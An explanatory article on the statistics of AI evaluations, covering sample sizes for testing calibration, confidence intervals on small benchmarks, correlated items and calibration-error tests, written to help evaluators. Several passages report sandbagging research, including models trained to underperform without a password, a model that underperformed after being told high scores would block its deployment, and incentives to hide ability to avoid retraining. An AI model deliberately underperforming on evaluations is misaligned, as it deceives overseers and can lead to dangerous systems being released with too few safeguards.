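# How Many Evaluation Items Are Needed to Show That a Model Is Calibrated or Sandbagging

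## Calibration, sandbagging and the burden of proof

Developers and outside testers judge AI language models largely by evaluations, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They want to learn from the scores whether they can trust the model's stated confidence and whether its score reflects its real ability. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A model is sandbagging if it deliberately scores below its real ability. Evaluators often have only a few dozen to a few hundred questions to test for either, and they need statistics to work out how much they can conclude from so few.

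Suppose a model answers 50 questions, gets 30 right (60%) and reports 60% confidence in every answer. This exact match between confidence and accuracy does not show that the model is calibrated, or that its ability on such questions is about 60%. Thirty right answers out of 50 are compatible with a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 46% to 72% (a 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions), so the model could be overconfident or underconfident by more than ten percentage points. A model that can answer 45 of the questions correctly but deliberately gets 15 of those wrong also scores 30, and if it reports 60% confidence throughout, it is calibrated while sandbagging.

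### The parts of a test

An item is one question or task, scored right or wrong. Repeated attempts at the same item do not add items. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test in which the model tries to turn 50 categories of crash in the Firefox browser into working exploits, with five attempts at each. The test has 250 trials but only 50 items, because more attempts at one crash reveal little about how the model would do on a different one.

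The null hypothesis is the claim that a test is designed to reject. Here it could be "when this model gives an answer 60% confidence, it is right 60% of the time". An evaluator worried about overconfidence will reject that claim if the model gets too few answers right, and has to decide beforehand how few is too few. The false-alarm rate, or alpha, is the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. Out of 50 answers given 60% confidence, a calibrated model would get 24 or fewer right about 5.7% of the time, and 23 or fewer about 3.1% of the time. An evaluator who will tolerate a false-alarm rate of at most 5% can therefore reject the claim only if the model gets 23 or fewer right.

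The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the model had scored 22 out of 50, the p-value would be 1.6%, and the evaluator would reject the null hypothesis. The actual score of 30 gives a p-value of about 55%. This means that a calibrated model would score 30 or lower about 55% of the time, not that the model has a 55% chance of being calibrated.

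Effect size is the distance between the truth and the null hypothesis, and power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis at a given effect size. Suppose the model's stated confidence is 60% but its real accuracy is 40%. The effect size is 20 points, and a test on 50 items detects the error 84% of the time. If the real accuracy is 50%, the effect size is 10 points and the power drops to 34%. Evaluators commonly aim for 80% power, so 50 items are enough to test for a 20-point error but far too few for a 10-point one. Halving the effect size roughly quadruples the number of items needed for the same power.

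### Four claims that need different evidence

An ordinary significance test can support the claim that a model is miscalibrated. The evaluator assumes the model is calibrated and looks for a result that would be improbable if it were. If the calibration error is large, a modest number of items is enough.

Showing that a model is calibrated is harder. The usual mistake is to infer calibration from a test that failed to reject it. In the example, a model with a real accuracy of 50% and a stated confidence of 60% passes the 50-item test about two times in three. Shorter tests are easier to pass, so counting a pass as proof would favor tests with fewer items. Every model passes a three-item test, even one that is never right, because a calibrated model would get all three items wrong 6.4% of the time, which is above the 5% limit.

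*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same asymmetry in the search for failures generally. Finding one failure proves that a system is not robust, but passing a targeted set of tests does not certify that it is. An evaluator who wants to show calibration has to shift the burden of proof by using an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the error is larger than some margin, and the evaluator needs enough data to reject it. The result is a claim with a margin, such as "calibrated to within ten points".

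The model in the example does not meet this standard, even though its score matched its confidence exactly. A model that was right only half the time would get 30 or more out of 50 about one time in ten, which is too often to rule out at the 5% level. No score out of 50 would establish calibration to within ten points around 60%.

To say that a model is sandbagging is to make a claim about an ability that its score may not show. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) credits van der Weij and colleagues with defining sandbagging as strategic underperformance during evaluation, and distinguishes it from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, define it more broadly as a model concealing its true capabilities. They trained models to underperform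 unless the prompt contained a password, and counted a model as a sandbagger only if the password raised its accuracy by at least ten points on some task, with a p-value under 5% on 100 samples.

Under that rule, the claim needs a second measurement, taken under conditions that bring out more of the model's ability. A low score alone is not enough, because weak models get low scores too. Outside the laboratory, where nobody planted the behaviour, a gap between the two measurements is not conclusive either, because a clumsy prompt or a broken tool can also lower a score. Van der Weij and colleagues' definition includes the word "strategic", so the claim also needs evidence of why the model did worse, which counts of right and wrong answers do not provide.

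"This model is not sandbagging" is the most demanding of the four claims. The null hypothesis is that the model can do appreciably better than it did, and the score alone cannot reject it. Leaving aside lucky guesses and leaked solutions, correct answers set a lower bound on ability, about 47% in the example, but wrong answers do not set an upper bound. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model may be capable of. *Propensities Please* (2026) observes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is relative to a capability that the evaluator may not know. Adding items reduces uncertainty about the score but does not help show whether the model could do better. If the model consistently answers as a weaker model would, a longer test only measures that weaker performance more precisely. Progress on that question requires elicitation,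 meaning prompting, training or other work intended to bring out a model's full ability, or some other source of evidence.

### Why a low score carries weight

Developers use evaluations of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, and a low score suggests that it needs fewer. Taylor and colleagues warn that if models sandbag, developers may release dangerous systems with fewer safeguards than those systems need.

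For example, OpenAI ran four evaluations of GPT-6 Astra for its "Critical" level of biological risk, which covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. The model did not cross the threshold on any of them, and OpenAI concluded that it did not have to treat the model as Critical. Anthropic reasons similarly about CoBench, an internal test in which a model diagnoses problems that Anthropic's engineers have already solved. It expects a model that could replace its research staff to score at least 85%, and counts a lower score as evidence that Mythos 5.1 could not replace them. Anthropic treats the score only as supporting evidence and gives more weight to its staff's experience of working with the model.

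A case in which a model openly withheld answers shows how far hidden ability could shift such a result. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit laboratory knowledge, with an indicative threshold of 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, but it had declined to answer many questions fully, as its safety training teaches it to. When OpenAI counted those responses as successes, the score rose by 16 questions to 90%, which is above the threshold.

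OpenAI could make that correction because refusals are recognisable, whereas a deliberate wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer. The equivalent correction for sandbagging would count every wrong answer as a concealed success, so every model would score 100%.

A model could have a reason to underperform. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that a model which recognises a test of dangerous abilities may expect a high score to bring scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal from use. Experiments show that models can act on such incentives when researchers create them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI "scheming", describes a study in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. The model did worse than it did without that information,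 and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

More recently, OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag on 400 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice set on dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. These results show that models can sandbag when instructed to or in a contrived situation. There is much less evidence on how often a model would do so of its own accord.

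### How large evaluations are in practice

Benchmarks for language models used to have thousands of questions, and some still do. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, describe a move towards smaller and more specialised sets, mainly because expert questions are expensive. CUAD, a set of 510 labelled legal contracts, cost an estimated $2 million. The table lists some of the benchmarks they cite, along with tests from the two 2026 system cards. The margin is the half-width of a 95% Wilson interval for a model that attempts each item once and gets half of them right.

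| Evaluation | Items | Margin (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evading DNA-synthesis screening, by pathogen | 10 | ±26 | Anthropic |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 15 | ±23 | Bowyer and colleagues |
| ExploitBench, flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 41 | ±15 | Anthropic |
| Firefox crash categories | 50 | ±13 | Anthropic |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 60 | ±12 | OpenAI |
| MLE-bench, machine-learning competitions | 75 | ±11 | Bowyer and colleagues |
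| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | ±9 | OpenAI |
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | about 300 | ±6 | Bowyer and colleagues |
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | ±5 | OpenAI |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 500 | ±4 | Bowyer and colleagues |
| ExploitGym, known software vulnerabilities | 869 | ±3 | Anthropic |

Some sets are smaller than any of these. Anthropic's long-form virology evaluation, which asks a model to plan how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish, has two tasks. Large benchmarks can also contain very small subsets. FrontierMath has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems, so a claim about a single branch of mathematics may rest on only one or two.

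The usual error bars are also unreliable for small sets. The textbook formula relies on an approximation that needs a lot of data, and it gives a margin of zero for a model that gets all 15 AIME problems right. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that even with 100 items, these nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones instead.

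Zhou and colleagues report that practitioners' guides commonly recommend even smaller test suites, of 10 to 50 cases. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because changes made early in development tend to have large effects, which a small sample can reveal. It adds that more mature systems may need larger and harder sets.

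This advice is sensible for a team looking for things to fix, but it applies poorly to calibration, particularly at the lower end of the range. With ten items and a 5% false-alarm rate, a model with a stated confidence of 60% and an accuracy of only 20% still passes the test about one time in three.

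## How many items a fixed-length accuracy test needs

In a fixed-length test, the evaluator chooses the number of items and the rejection rule before seeing any answers. Suppose a model says it is 90% sure of every answer, but the evaluator suspects it is right only 80% of the time. Testing that suspicion takes 70 to 80 items. If the real accuracy is 85%, the test needs 250 to 270. The lower figures come from a quick formula and the higher ones from an exact calculation. All these figures assume the items are unrelated, which is often untrue.

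### The exact binomial test

Suppose the evaluator has 50 items. If the model is calibrated, each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the number of wrong answers follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k errors in n items is C(n,k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick which k answers are wrong. Krishnamoorthy and Peng point out in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion* that testing the number of errors is equivalent to testing the number of right answers.

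The evaluator first finds the cut-off, using only the null hypothesis. A calibrated model makes nine or more errors 5.8% of the time, which is just over the 5% limit, and ten or more 2.5% of the time. The evaluator therefore rejects calibration if the model makes ten or more errors, which means 40 or fewer right answers out of 50.

The test's power is the same sum calculated with the model's true error rate. A model that is right 80% of the time makes ten or more errors in 50 items with probability 56%, so the test fails to detect its overconfidence 44% of the time. At 85% accuracy, the power is only 21%.

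To choose a test length, the evaluator repeats this calculation with more items until the power reaches 80%. A'Hern (2001) did this in *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs* for small drug trials that test whether a treatment works often enough to justify a larger trial. The arithmetic is the same for a language model. Distinguishing a 10% error rate from a 20% error rate takes 78 items, and the evaluator rejects the 10% rate if the model makes 13 or more errors. The false-alarm rate is then 4.5% and the power is 80.8%. Distinguishing 10% from 15% takes 270 items, with 36 or more errors needed to reject the 10% rate.

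The evaluator can stop at the 13th error, because no later answer can change the verdict. Stopping early for other reasons, such as a run of wrong answers that looks convincing, raises the false-alarm rate unless the test accounts for it.

### The approximate formula

The quick formula replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve. Write p₀ for the accuracy under the null hypothesis and p₁ for the accuracy under the alternative. A calibrated model's score has a standard deviation of √(p₀(1−p₀)/n), and the cut-off has to lie z_α of these below p₀. For a 5% false-alarm rate, z_α is 1.645. To give the test enough power, the same cut-off has to lie z_β standard deviations above p₁, using the standard deviation that goes with p₁. For 80% power, z_β is 0.842. The gap between p₀ and p₁ must be wide enough for both distances, and solving for n gives:

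n = [ (z_α √(p₀(1−p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1−p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

Testing 90% against 80% requires [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]², or about 69 items. Testing 90% against 85% requires [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.05]², or about 252. To catch underconfidence as well as overconfidence, an evaluator replaces 1.645 with 1.96, which raises the first number from 69 to about 86.

The formula gives too few items here. *Sample sizes required*, a page in NIST's statistics handbook, includes a correction that adds 1 divided by the gap, or 10 items for a ten-point gap and 20 for a five-point gap. The table compares the formula, with and without the correction, to A'Hern's exact figures for a model that claims 90% confidence.

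| Real accuracy | Formula | Formula with correction | Exact test | Errors needed to reject | Exact test at 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 252 | 272 | 270 | 36 | 368 |
| 80% | 69 | 79 | 78 | 13 | 109 |
| 75% | 33 | 39 | 40 | 8 | 55 |
| 70% | 19 | 24 | 25 | 6 | 33 |
| 60% | 9 | 12 | 13 | 4 | 18 |

The corrected formula is within two items of the exact answer in every row, so it is good enough for a first plan.

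The number of items needed depends on the stated confidence as well as the size of the error. Right-or-wrong scores are noisiest when accuracy is near 50%, so a ten-point error is harder to detect there. According to A'Hern's tables, detecting ten points of overconfidence takes 52 items at a stated confidence of 95%, 78 at 90%, 116 at 80% and 158 at 60%. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises the 78 items to 122, and also requiring 90% power raises the number to 160.

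### Why the exact figures differ

With 69 items, the bell-curve calculation puts the cut-off at an accuracy of 84.06%, and a score of 58 out of 69 falls just below it. A calibrated model scores 58 or lower 8.0% of the time, well above the intended false-alarm rate of 5%. The bell curve is symmetrical, but the distribution of rare errors has a longer tail on the high side, so high error counts are more common than the curve predicts.

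Lowering the cut-off to 57 reduces the false-alarm rate to 4.0%, but also reduces the power to 75%. No cut-off gives exactly 5%, because errors are counted in whole numbers. The evaluator has to accept a rate below the limit and use more items to recover the lost power.

A'Hern notes that exact tests usually need more items than the formula gives, but there are exceptions. In an example from Krishnamoorthy and Peng, showing that a success rate exceeds 90% when the true rate is 95% takes 183 items by the formula and 179 by the exact calculation.

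Whole-number cut-offs also mean that a longer test can have less power. In the running example, a 79-item test that rejects at 13 errors has 82% power. With 80 items, a cut-off of 13 would push the false-alarm rate over 5%, so the cut-off moves to 14 and the power drops to 75%. The documentation for the statistics package SAS calls this pattern a "sawtooth". The power then climbs and drops again, and stays above 80% only from 89 items onwards. An evaluator who can fix the length should use 78 or 79 items. One who expects to discard a few faulty items afterwards would do better to plan for about 95 and recompute the cut-off for those that remain.

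### The Clopper–Pearson interval and the rule of three

A test evaluates one hypothesis about accuracy, while a confidence interval gives the range of accuracies that fit the score. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every accuracy that the exact binomial test does not reject. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is the accuracy at which a score at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the accuracy at which a score at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time.

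For 30 right answers out of 50, the interval runs from 45% to 74%, slightly wider than the Wilson interval of 46% to 72%. It is wider because it is guaranteed to contain the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy is.

A one-sided confidence interval puts the whole 5% on one side and gives the same result as the one-sided test. If the model in the running example gets 65 of 78 items right, exactly the cut-off, the upper limit on its accuracy is 89.8%, just below the claimed 90%.

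The calculation is simplest when nothing goes wrong. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n items is (1−p)^n. Setting this equal to alpha and solving gives the one-sided upper limit:

p = 1 − alpha^(1/n)

If a model makes no errors on n items, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.) After 50 items without an error, the exact limit is 5.8%, against 6% by the rule. After 100 items it is 3.0%, and after 300 it is 1.0%. After only ten items, the exact limit is 26% and the rule gives 30%, so the rule slightly overstates the limit for short tests. The same bound applies to claims that a harmful behaviour is rare.

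*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson limit to decide whether to accept control software whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect. The software passes only if the upper limit on its failure rate is below the rate the buyer will tolerate. At 95% confidence and a tolerated rate of 5%, it would need 59 trials without a failure, or 93 trials with one failure. GS and colleagues reject the usual bell-curve interval for this purpose because it is unreliable when failure rates are close to 0 or 1, as they tend to be in safety claims.

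### Why ordinary error bars fail on small sets

Most evaluators who report error bars use the bell-curve interval, which is the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(a(1−a)/n), where a is the observed accuracy and n is the number of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score, which improved on common practice. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

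The formula estimates the noise from the same few answers as the accuracy. When a model scores near 0% or 100%, a(1−a) is close to zero and the interval shrinks, even if there are too few items to justify a narrow one. The interval is also symmetrical, so it can extend past 100%. The table shows the 95% intervals for two scores on a 20-item set.

| Method | 19 of 20 right | 20 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
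| Bell curve | 85% to 105% | 100% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 75% to 99.9% | 83% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76% to 99% | 84% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 76% to 99% | 84% to 99.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a 20-question tool-use test in which models spell words with 26 tools, one for each letter.

They also measured how often the intervals are wrong. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They repeated this simulation of 80,000 evaluations with five random seeds. Because they knew the true accuracies, they could count how often each interval contained the right one.

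The bell-curve intervals contained the true accuracy less often than they should have at every size. Coverage was best at 100 items, at 92.5%, and is much worse on very small sets. Under the same assumptions, half of all three-item evaluations come out all right or all wrong. The interval then has no width and misses the true accuracy, so coverage cannot exceed 50%. At ten items, coverage is about 77%.

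Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers many times, also contained the true value too rarely. They share the weakness at the extremes, since resampling 20 right answers always gives 20 right answers. Based on simulations with sets of 15 to 100 items, Arawjo also warns against using the bootstrap below 100 items.

The Wilson and Bayesian intervals that Bowyer and colleagues recommend keep a nonzero width at a perfect score. The Wilson interval uses the noise expected at each candidate accuracy instead of at the observed one. The Bayesian method starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely and updates on the answers. This gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + the number of right answers and 1 + the number of wrong answers, and the interval is its middle 95%. Both intervals came close to their stated coverage even on small sets. Arawjo also recommends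 Wilson for right-or-wrong scores.

The extra width of the Clopper–Pearson interval is worth having when an evaluator has to guarantee a limit, as in a safety claim, because Wilson's coverage is only approximate. Krishnamoorthy and Peng warn that it can fall well below 95% for some combinations of accuracy and sample size. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson wider than it needs to be, which is a fair objection when the aim is to describe a score.

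Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues less than their respective recommendations suggest. Miller's method assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands. In Miller's planning example, detecting a three-point difference between two models takes about 969 questions when both models answer the same ones. The choice of interval makes little difference at that size, but it does matter at 50 items.

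### Related items count for less

The items in a binomial test can vary in difficulty, but the evaluator must draw them independently from the larger set of questions that the claim is about. Many evaluations break this condition because they include several questions about one passage or several versions of one problem. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get all the questions about it wrong.

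The cost depends on the size of the groups, m, and on the correlation between the scores of two items in the same group, ρ. Survey statisticians call the resulting penalty the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. For 100 items in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 100 items give about as much information as 33 independent ones. The test for 80% accuracy would then need about 234 items instead of 78.

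Adding questions about the same passages or problems hardly helps, so the evaluator needs more passages or problems. With 20 groups and a correlation of 0.5 between items in the same group, 100 items give as much information as 33 independent items, and 1,000 give as much as 39. The limit is 40, however many items each group contains.

Ignoring the groups reduces power and also makes false rejections more common. In this example, the true spread of the score is √3, or about 1.7, times what the binomial test assumes, so an evaluator who uses the ordinary 5% cut-off would wrongly reject a calibrated model roughly 17% of the time.

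Benchmarks vary widely in how closely their items are related. Miller compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for groups of related items, using results from Anthropic's models. The adjustment raised the standard error by 10% on RACE-H, a reading test, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in several languages. It tripled the standard error on DROP, another reading test, which means that DROP's questions were only as informative as about a ninth as many independent questions.

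Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows how much a small evaluation's score can vary when its problems share templates. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school maths problems made by filling in templates. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small maths model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, but in the second they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

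Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. In SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in 12 software projects, the typical correlation between tasks from the same project is under 0.04. Qiu still found that 40 tasks from two projects measure accuracy only about as precisely as 26 tasks drawn at random.

Adjusting the error bars afterwards works poorly when there are few groups, because a handful of passages or projects is too few to estimate how much such groups differ. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, the standard adjustment still gave intervals that were too narrow on small sets, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage. Qiu tested a bootstrap that resamples whole groups, and its nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one.

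Qiu corrects for this by estimating the correlation from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for single-attempt scores on the concentrated sets. For planning a SWE-bench evaluation, public results from three earlier systems were almost as useful as results from ten. But the correlation differs from model to model, so the evaluator should estimate it again once the new results are in.

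### What repeated answers add

Asking a model the same question several times is the extreme case of related items. It helps with one source of noise and does nothing about another. Miller separates the two. Scores vary because some items are harder than others, and the evaluator happened to draw these ones. They also vary because a model may answer the same item correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. With n items and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is:

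(variance between items + average variance within an item / K) / n

More answers shrink only the second term. When K is large, the evaluator knows almost exactly how the model does on these items, but still has only n items to judge how it would do on others.

In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. The variance between items is then 1/12, and the average variance within an item is 1/6. Averaging two answers per item cuts the total variance by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. A test of 50 items with two answers each is thus as precise as one of 75 items with one answer each. Four answers per item make it as precise as 100 single-answer items, and more answers can't raise that above 150.

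Under the same assumption, the 250 attempts in Anthropic's Firefox test give as much information as about 107 single attempts, each at a different crash. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, repeating the question adds no information.

The evaluator should therefore average the answers to each item and treat the averages as the data. The averages can be fractions, so the exact binomial test no longer applies to them directly.

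For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first, Miller suggests using the probability the model gives to the right option as the score, which removes the noise within items.

Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, is not a substitute. It makes the answers more repeatable but also changes the behaviour being tested. In another of Miller's examples, a true-or-false test, setting the temperature to zero makes the model either always right or always wrong on each item. This raises the variance between items from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated answers cannot reduce that variance.

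## Testing whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A model can be miscalibrated even when its average confidence equals its average accuracy. Suppose it states 60% confidence for half its answers and gets 70% of those right, and states 90% for the other half and gets 80% of those right. Both averages are 75%, even though every stated figure is off by ten points. To detect this, an evaluator has to compare confidence with accuracy in each part of the confidence range, which leaves fewer items for each comparison.

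### Expected calibration error and its bias

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, ignoring their signs and weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

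Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. The model above has an ECE of 0.10. *The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) describes two common ways to draw the bins. Each bin can cover an equal range of confidence or hold an equal number of answers.

The formula ignores the sign of each bin's gap, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might give 100 answers with confidence near 80%, sorted into ten bins of ten. Each bin should contain eight right answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 1.26. The actual number differs from eight by an average of 0.97, which is a gap of 0.097 between accuracy and confidence. The model's measured ECE is therefore about 0.10 on average, although its true ECE is zero. This noise shrinks slowly as the number of items grows.

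| Items, in ten equal bins | Answers per bin | Average ECE of a calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.131 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.097 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.070 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.045 |
| 2,500 | 250 | 0.020 |

For a calibrated model with equally filled bins, the noise in measured ECE is roughly 0.8 × √(p(1−p) × B / n), where p is the stated confidence, B is the number of bins and n is the number of items. A model that states 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time has a true ECE of 0.10, but on 100 items in ten bins its measured ECE averages 0.14. A measured ECE of 0.12 could easily come from this model or a calibrated one.

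Using fewer bins reduces the noise but lets opposite errors cancel within a bin. With a single bin, the noise on 100 items falls to about 0.03, but the model that was ten points off at both 60% and 90% would appear calibrated. More bins increase the noise. If every answer has its own bin, a calibrated model with 80% confidence has an average ECE of 0.32, however many items it answers. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) points out that this happens without binning when confidence varies continuously, because almost no two answers have exactly the same confidence.

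For language models, the evaluator also has to decide what a stated confidence refers to, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence in one particular answer from confidence that the model will solve the question on a typical attempt. If a model solves a question on six attempts out of ten, its confidence for a typical attempt should be 60%, even though each particular answer is either right or wrong. The tests below score one answer per question.

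### Tests that use bins

An evaluator can allow for the noise by simulating it. A computer keeps the model's stated confidences, marks each answer right with a probability equal to its stated confidence, and calculates the ECE. Repeating this thousands of times shows the range of ECEs a calibrated model would get on this set. If the real ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, the evaluator rejects the hypothesis that the model is calibrated. In a variant called consistency resampling, each simulation also redraws the confidences at random from those the model stated.

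In the 100-item example, the cut-off is an ECE of 0.15, which a calibrated model reaches just under 4% of the time. The model overconfident by ten points reaches it only about 38% of the time.

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which two statisticians published in 1980 to check logistic regression models, uses squared gaps. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence into groups, usually ten of equal size. In each group, the expected number of right answers is the sum of the stated confidences. The evaluator then calculates:

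H = Σ (right answers in group b − expected number)² / (n_b × c_b × (1 − c_b))

The average confidence in the group is c_b, and the denominator is roughly the variance that chance alone would produce. A group of ten answers at 80% should have eight right. If only five are right, the group adds 3² / 1.6, or 5.6, to the total. A calibrated model averages about 1 per group, and with ten groups its total exceeds the cut-off of 18.3 about 5% of the time, according to the chi-squared distribution. The cut-off falls to 15.5 if the evaluator adjusted the confidences using the same answers. The chi-squared approximation is poor when groups are small and confidence is high, because ten answers at 95% should contain only half an error on average, but simulated cut-offs avoid this problem.

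In the 100-item example, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test detects ten points of overconfidence about half the time. A one-sided binomial test that pools all 100 answers detects it 70% of the time. The binned tests lose power because they also test for errors in other directions and patterns. If the main worry is general overconfidence, an evaluator with 100 or 200 items does better with the single overall test, though it can miss errors that cancel out.

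A method dating back to the statistician David Cox in 1958 lies between the two. The evaluator fits a two-parameter curve of accuracy against stated confidence, then tests whether the curve matches perfect calibration. This can detect a model that is overconfident at one end and underconfident at the other, but it misses more complicated patterns.

All these tests require choosing the number of items in advance. An evaluator who wants to check the result after every answer needs e-value tests instead.

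### How T-Cal works

The result of a binned test can depend on how the evaluator draws the bins. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, developed a test that tries many bin counts and subtracts the noise from each result. For each answer, the gap is 1 (if right) or 0 (if wrong) minus the stated confidence. The test then calculates for each bin:

(average gap)² − (sum of squared gaps) / n_b²

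The first term is the squared calibration gap, inflated by noise, and the second is an estimate of that noise. Suppose a bin has ten answers, each given with 80% confidence. If five are right, the average gap is −0.3, so the first term is 0.09. Subtracting the second term, 0.034, leaves 0.056. If eight are right, the first term is zero and the result is −0.016. For a calibrated model, the result averages exactly zero over many bins.

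The subtraction works because it leaves only the products of gaps from pairs of different answers. If the model is calibrated, the gaps average zero, so the products for independent answers do too. If the model is overconfident in that bin, both gaps tend to be negative, so their product tends to be positive.

Lee and colleagues constructed an underconfident model whose uncorrected score is lower (better), on average, than that of a perfectly calibrated model. The underconfident model's answers vary less than its confidence implies, so they add less noise to the score, and this reduction is larger than the increase from its real calibration error. The correction removes the effect.

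The evaluator weights each bin by its share of the answers and adds up the results to get the final statistic. The best number of bins depends on how smoothly the calibration gap varies with confidence. If the gap can change only at a limited rate, the best number grows like n^(2/5), which gives about 8 bins for 200 items and 39 for 10,000. Since the evaluator does not usually know how smooth the gap is, the full test runs with 2, 4, 8 and more bins, and rejects calibration if any run does. It divides the false-alarm rate among the runs to keep the overall rate at 5%. With 200 items, the test uses 13 runs, each with a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. Lee and colleagues recommend simulated cut-offs because those from their theorem are too cautious in practice.

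### What T-Cal can and cannot detect

Lee and colleagues also prove that some miscalibration is undetectable if the evaluator assumes only that the calibration gap is a continuous function of confidence, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. For any number of items, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will detect some models with a calibration error of 0.1 no more than about 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting one model in 20 at random.

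The gap between stated confidence and accuracy can be continuous and still swing up and down very quickly. A model could be right 90% of the time at a confidence of 80.01% and 70% of the time at 80.02%, and keep alternating like this across the whole range. A finite sample has too few answers at nearly identical confidences to reveal the pattern. In any bin wide enough to hold a useful number of answers, the model's overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out.

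The problem disappears if the model states its confidence only in a few round figures, such as 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The evaluator can then run an exact binomial test at each level, with a stricter false-alarm rate to allow for several tests. With ten levels and a rate of 0.5% at each, detecting that a model is only 80% accurate when it states 90% confidence takes about 133 items at that level, compared with 78 for a single test.

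For confidence on a continuous scale, the evaluator has to assume that the gap between confidence and accuracy changes gradually. If its rate of change has a fixed limit, the smallest error that T-Cal can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), and Lee and colleagues prove that no test can improve on that rate. Detecting an error half as large then takes about 5.7 (2^2.5) times as many items, compared with about four times as many at a single confidence level. The multiplier falls towards four as the gap becomes smoother. The rate alone does not give the number of items needed to detect a particular error, because it leaves out a constant that depends on the false-alarm rate, the power and the smoothness.

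The detection guarantee also assumes that confidences are spread fairly evenly over the range. Language models often give nearly all their answers very high confidence, which violates this assumption. The 5% limit on false alarms does not depend on either assumption.

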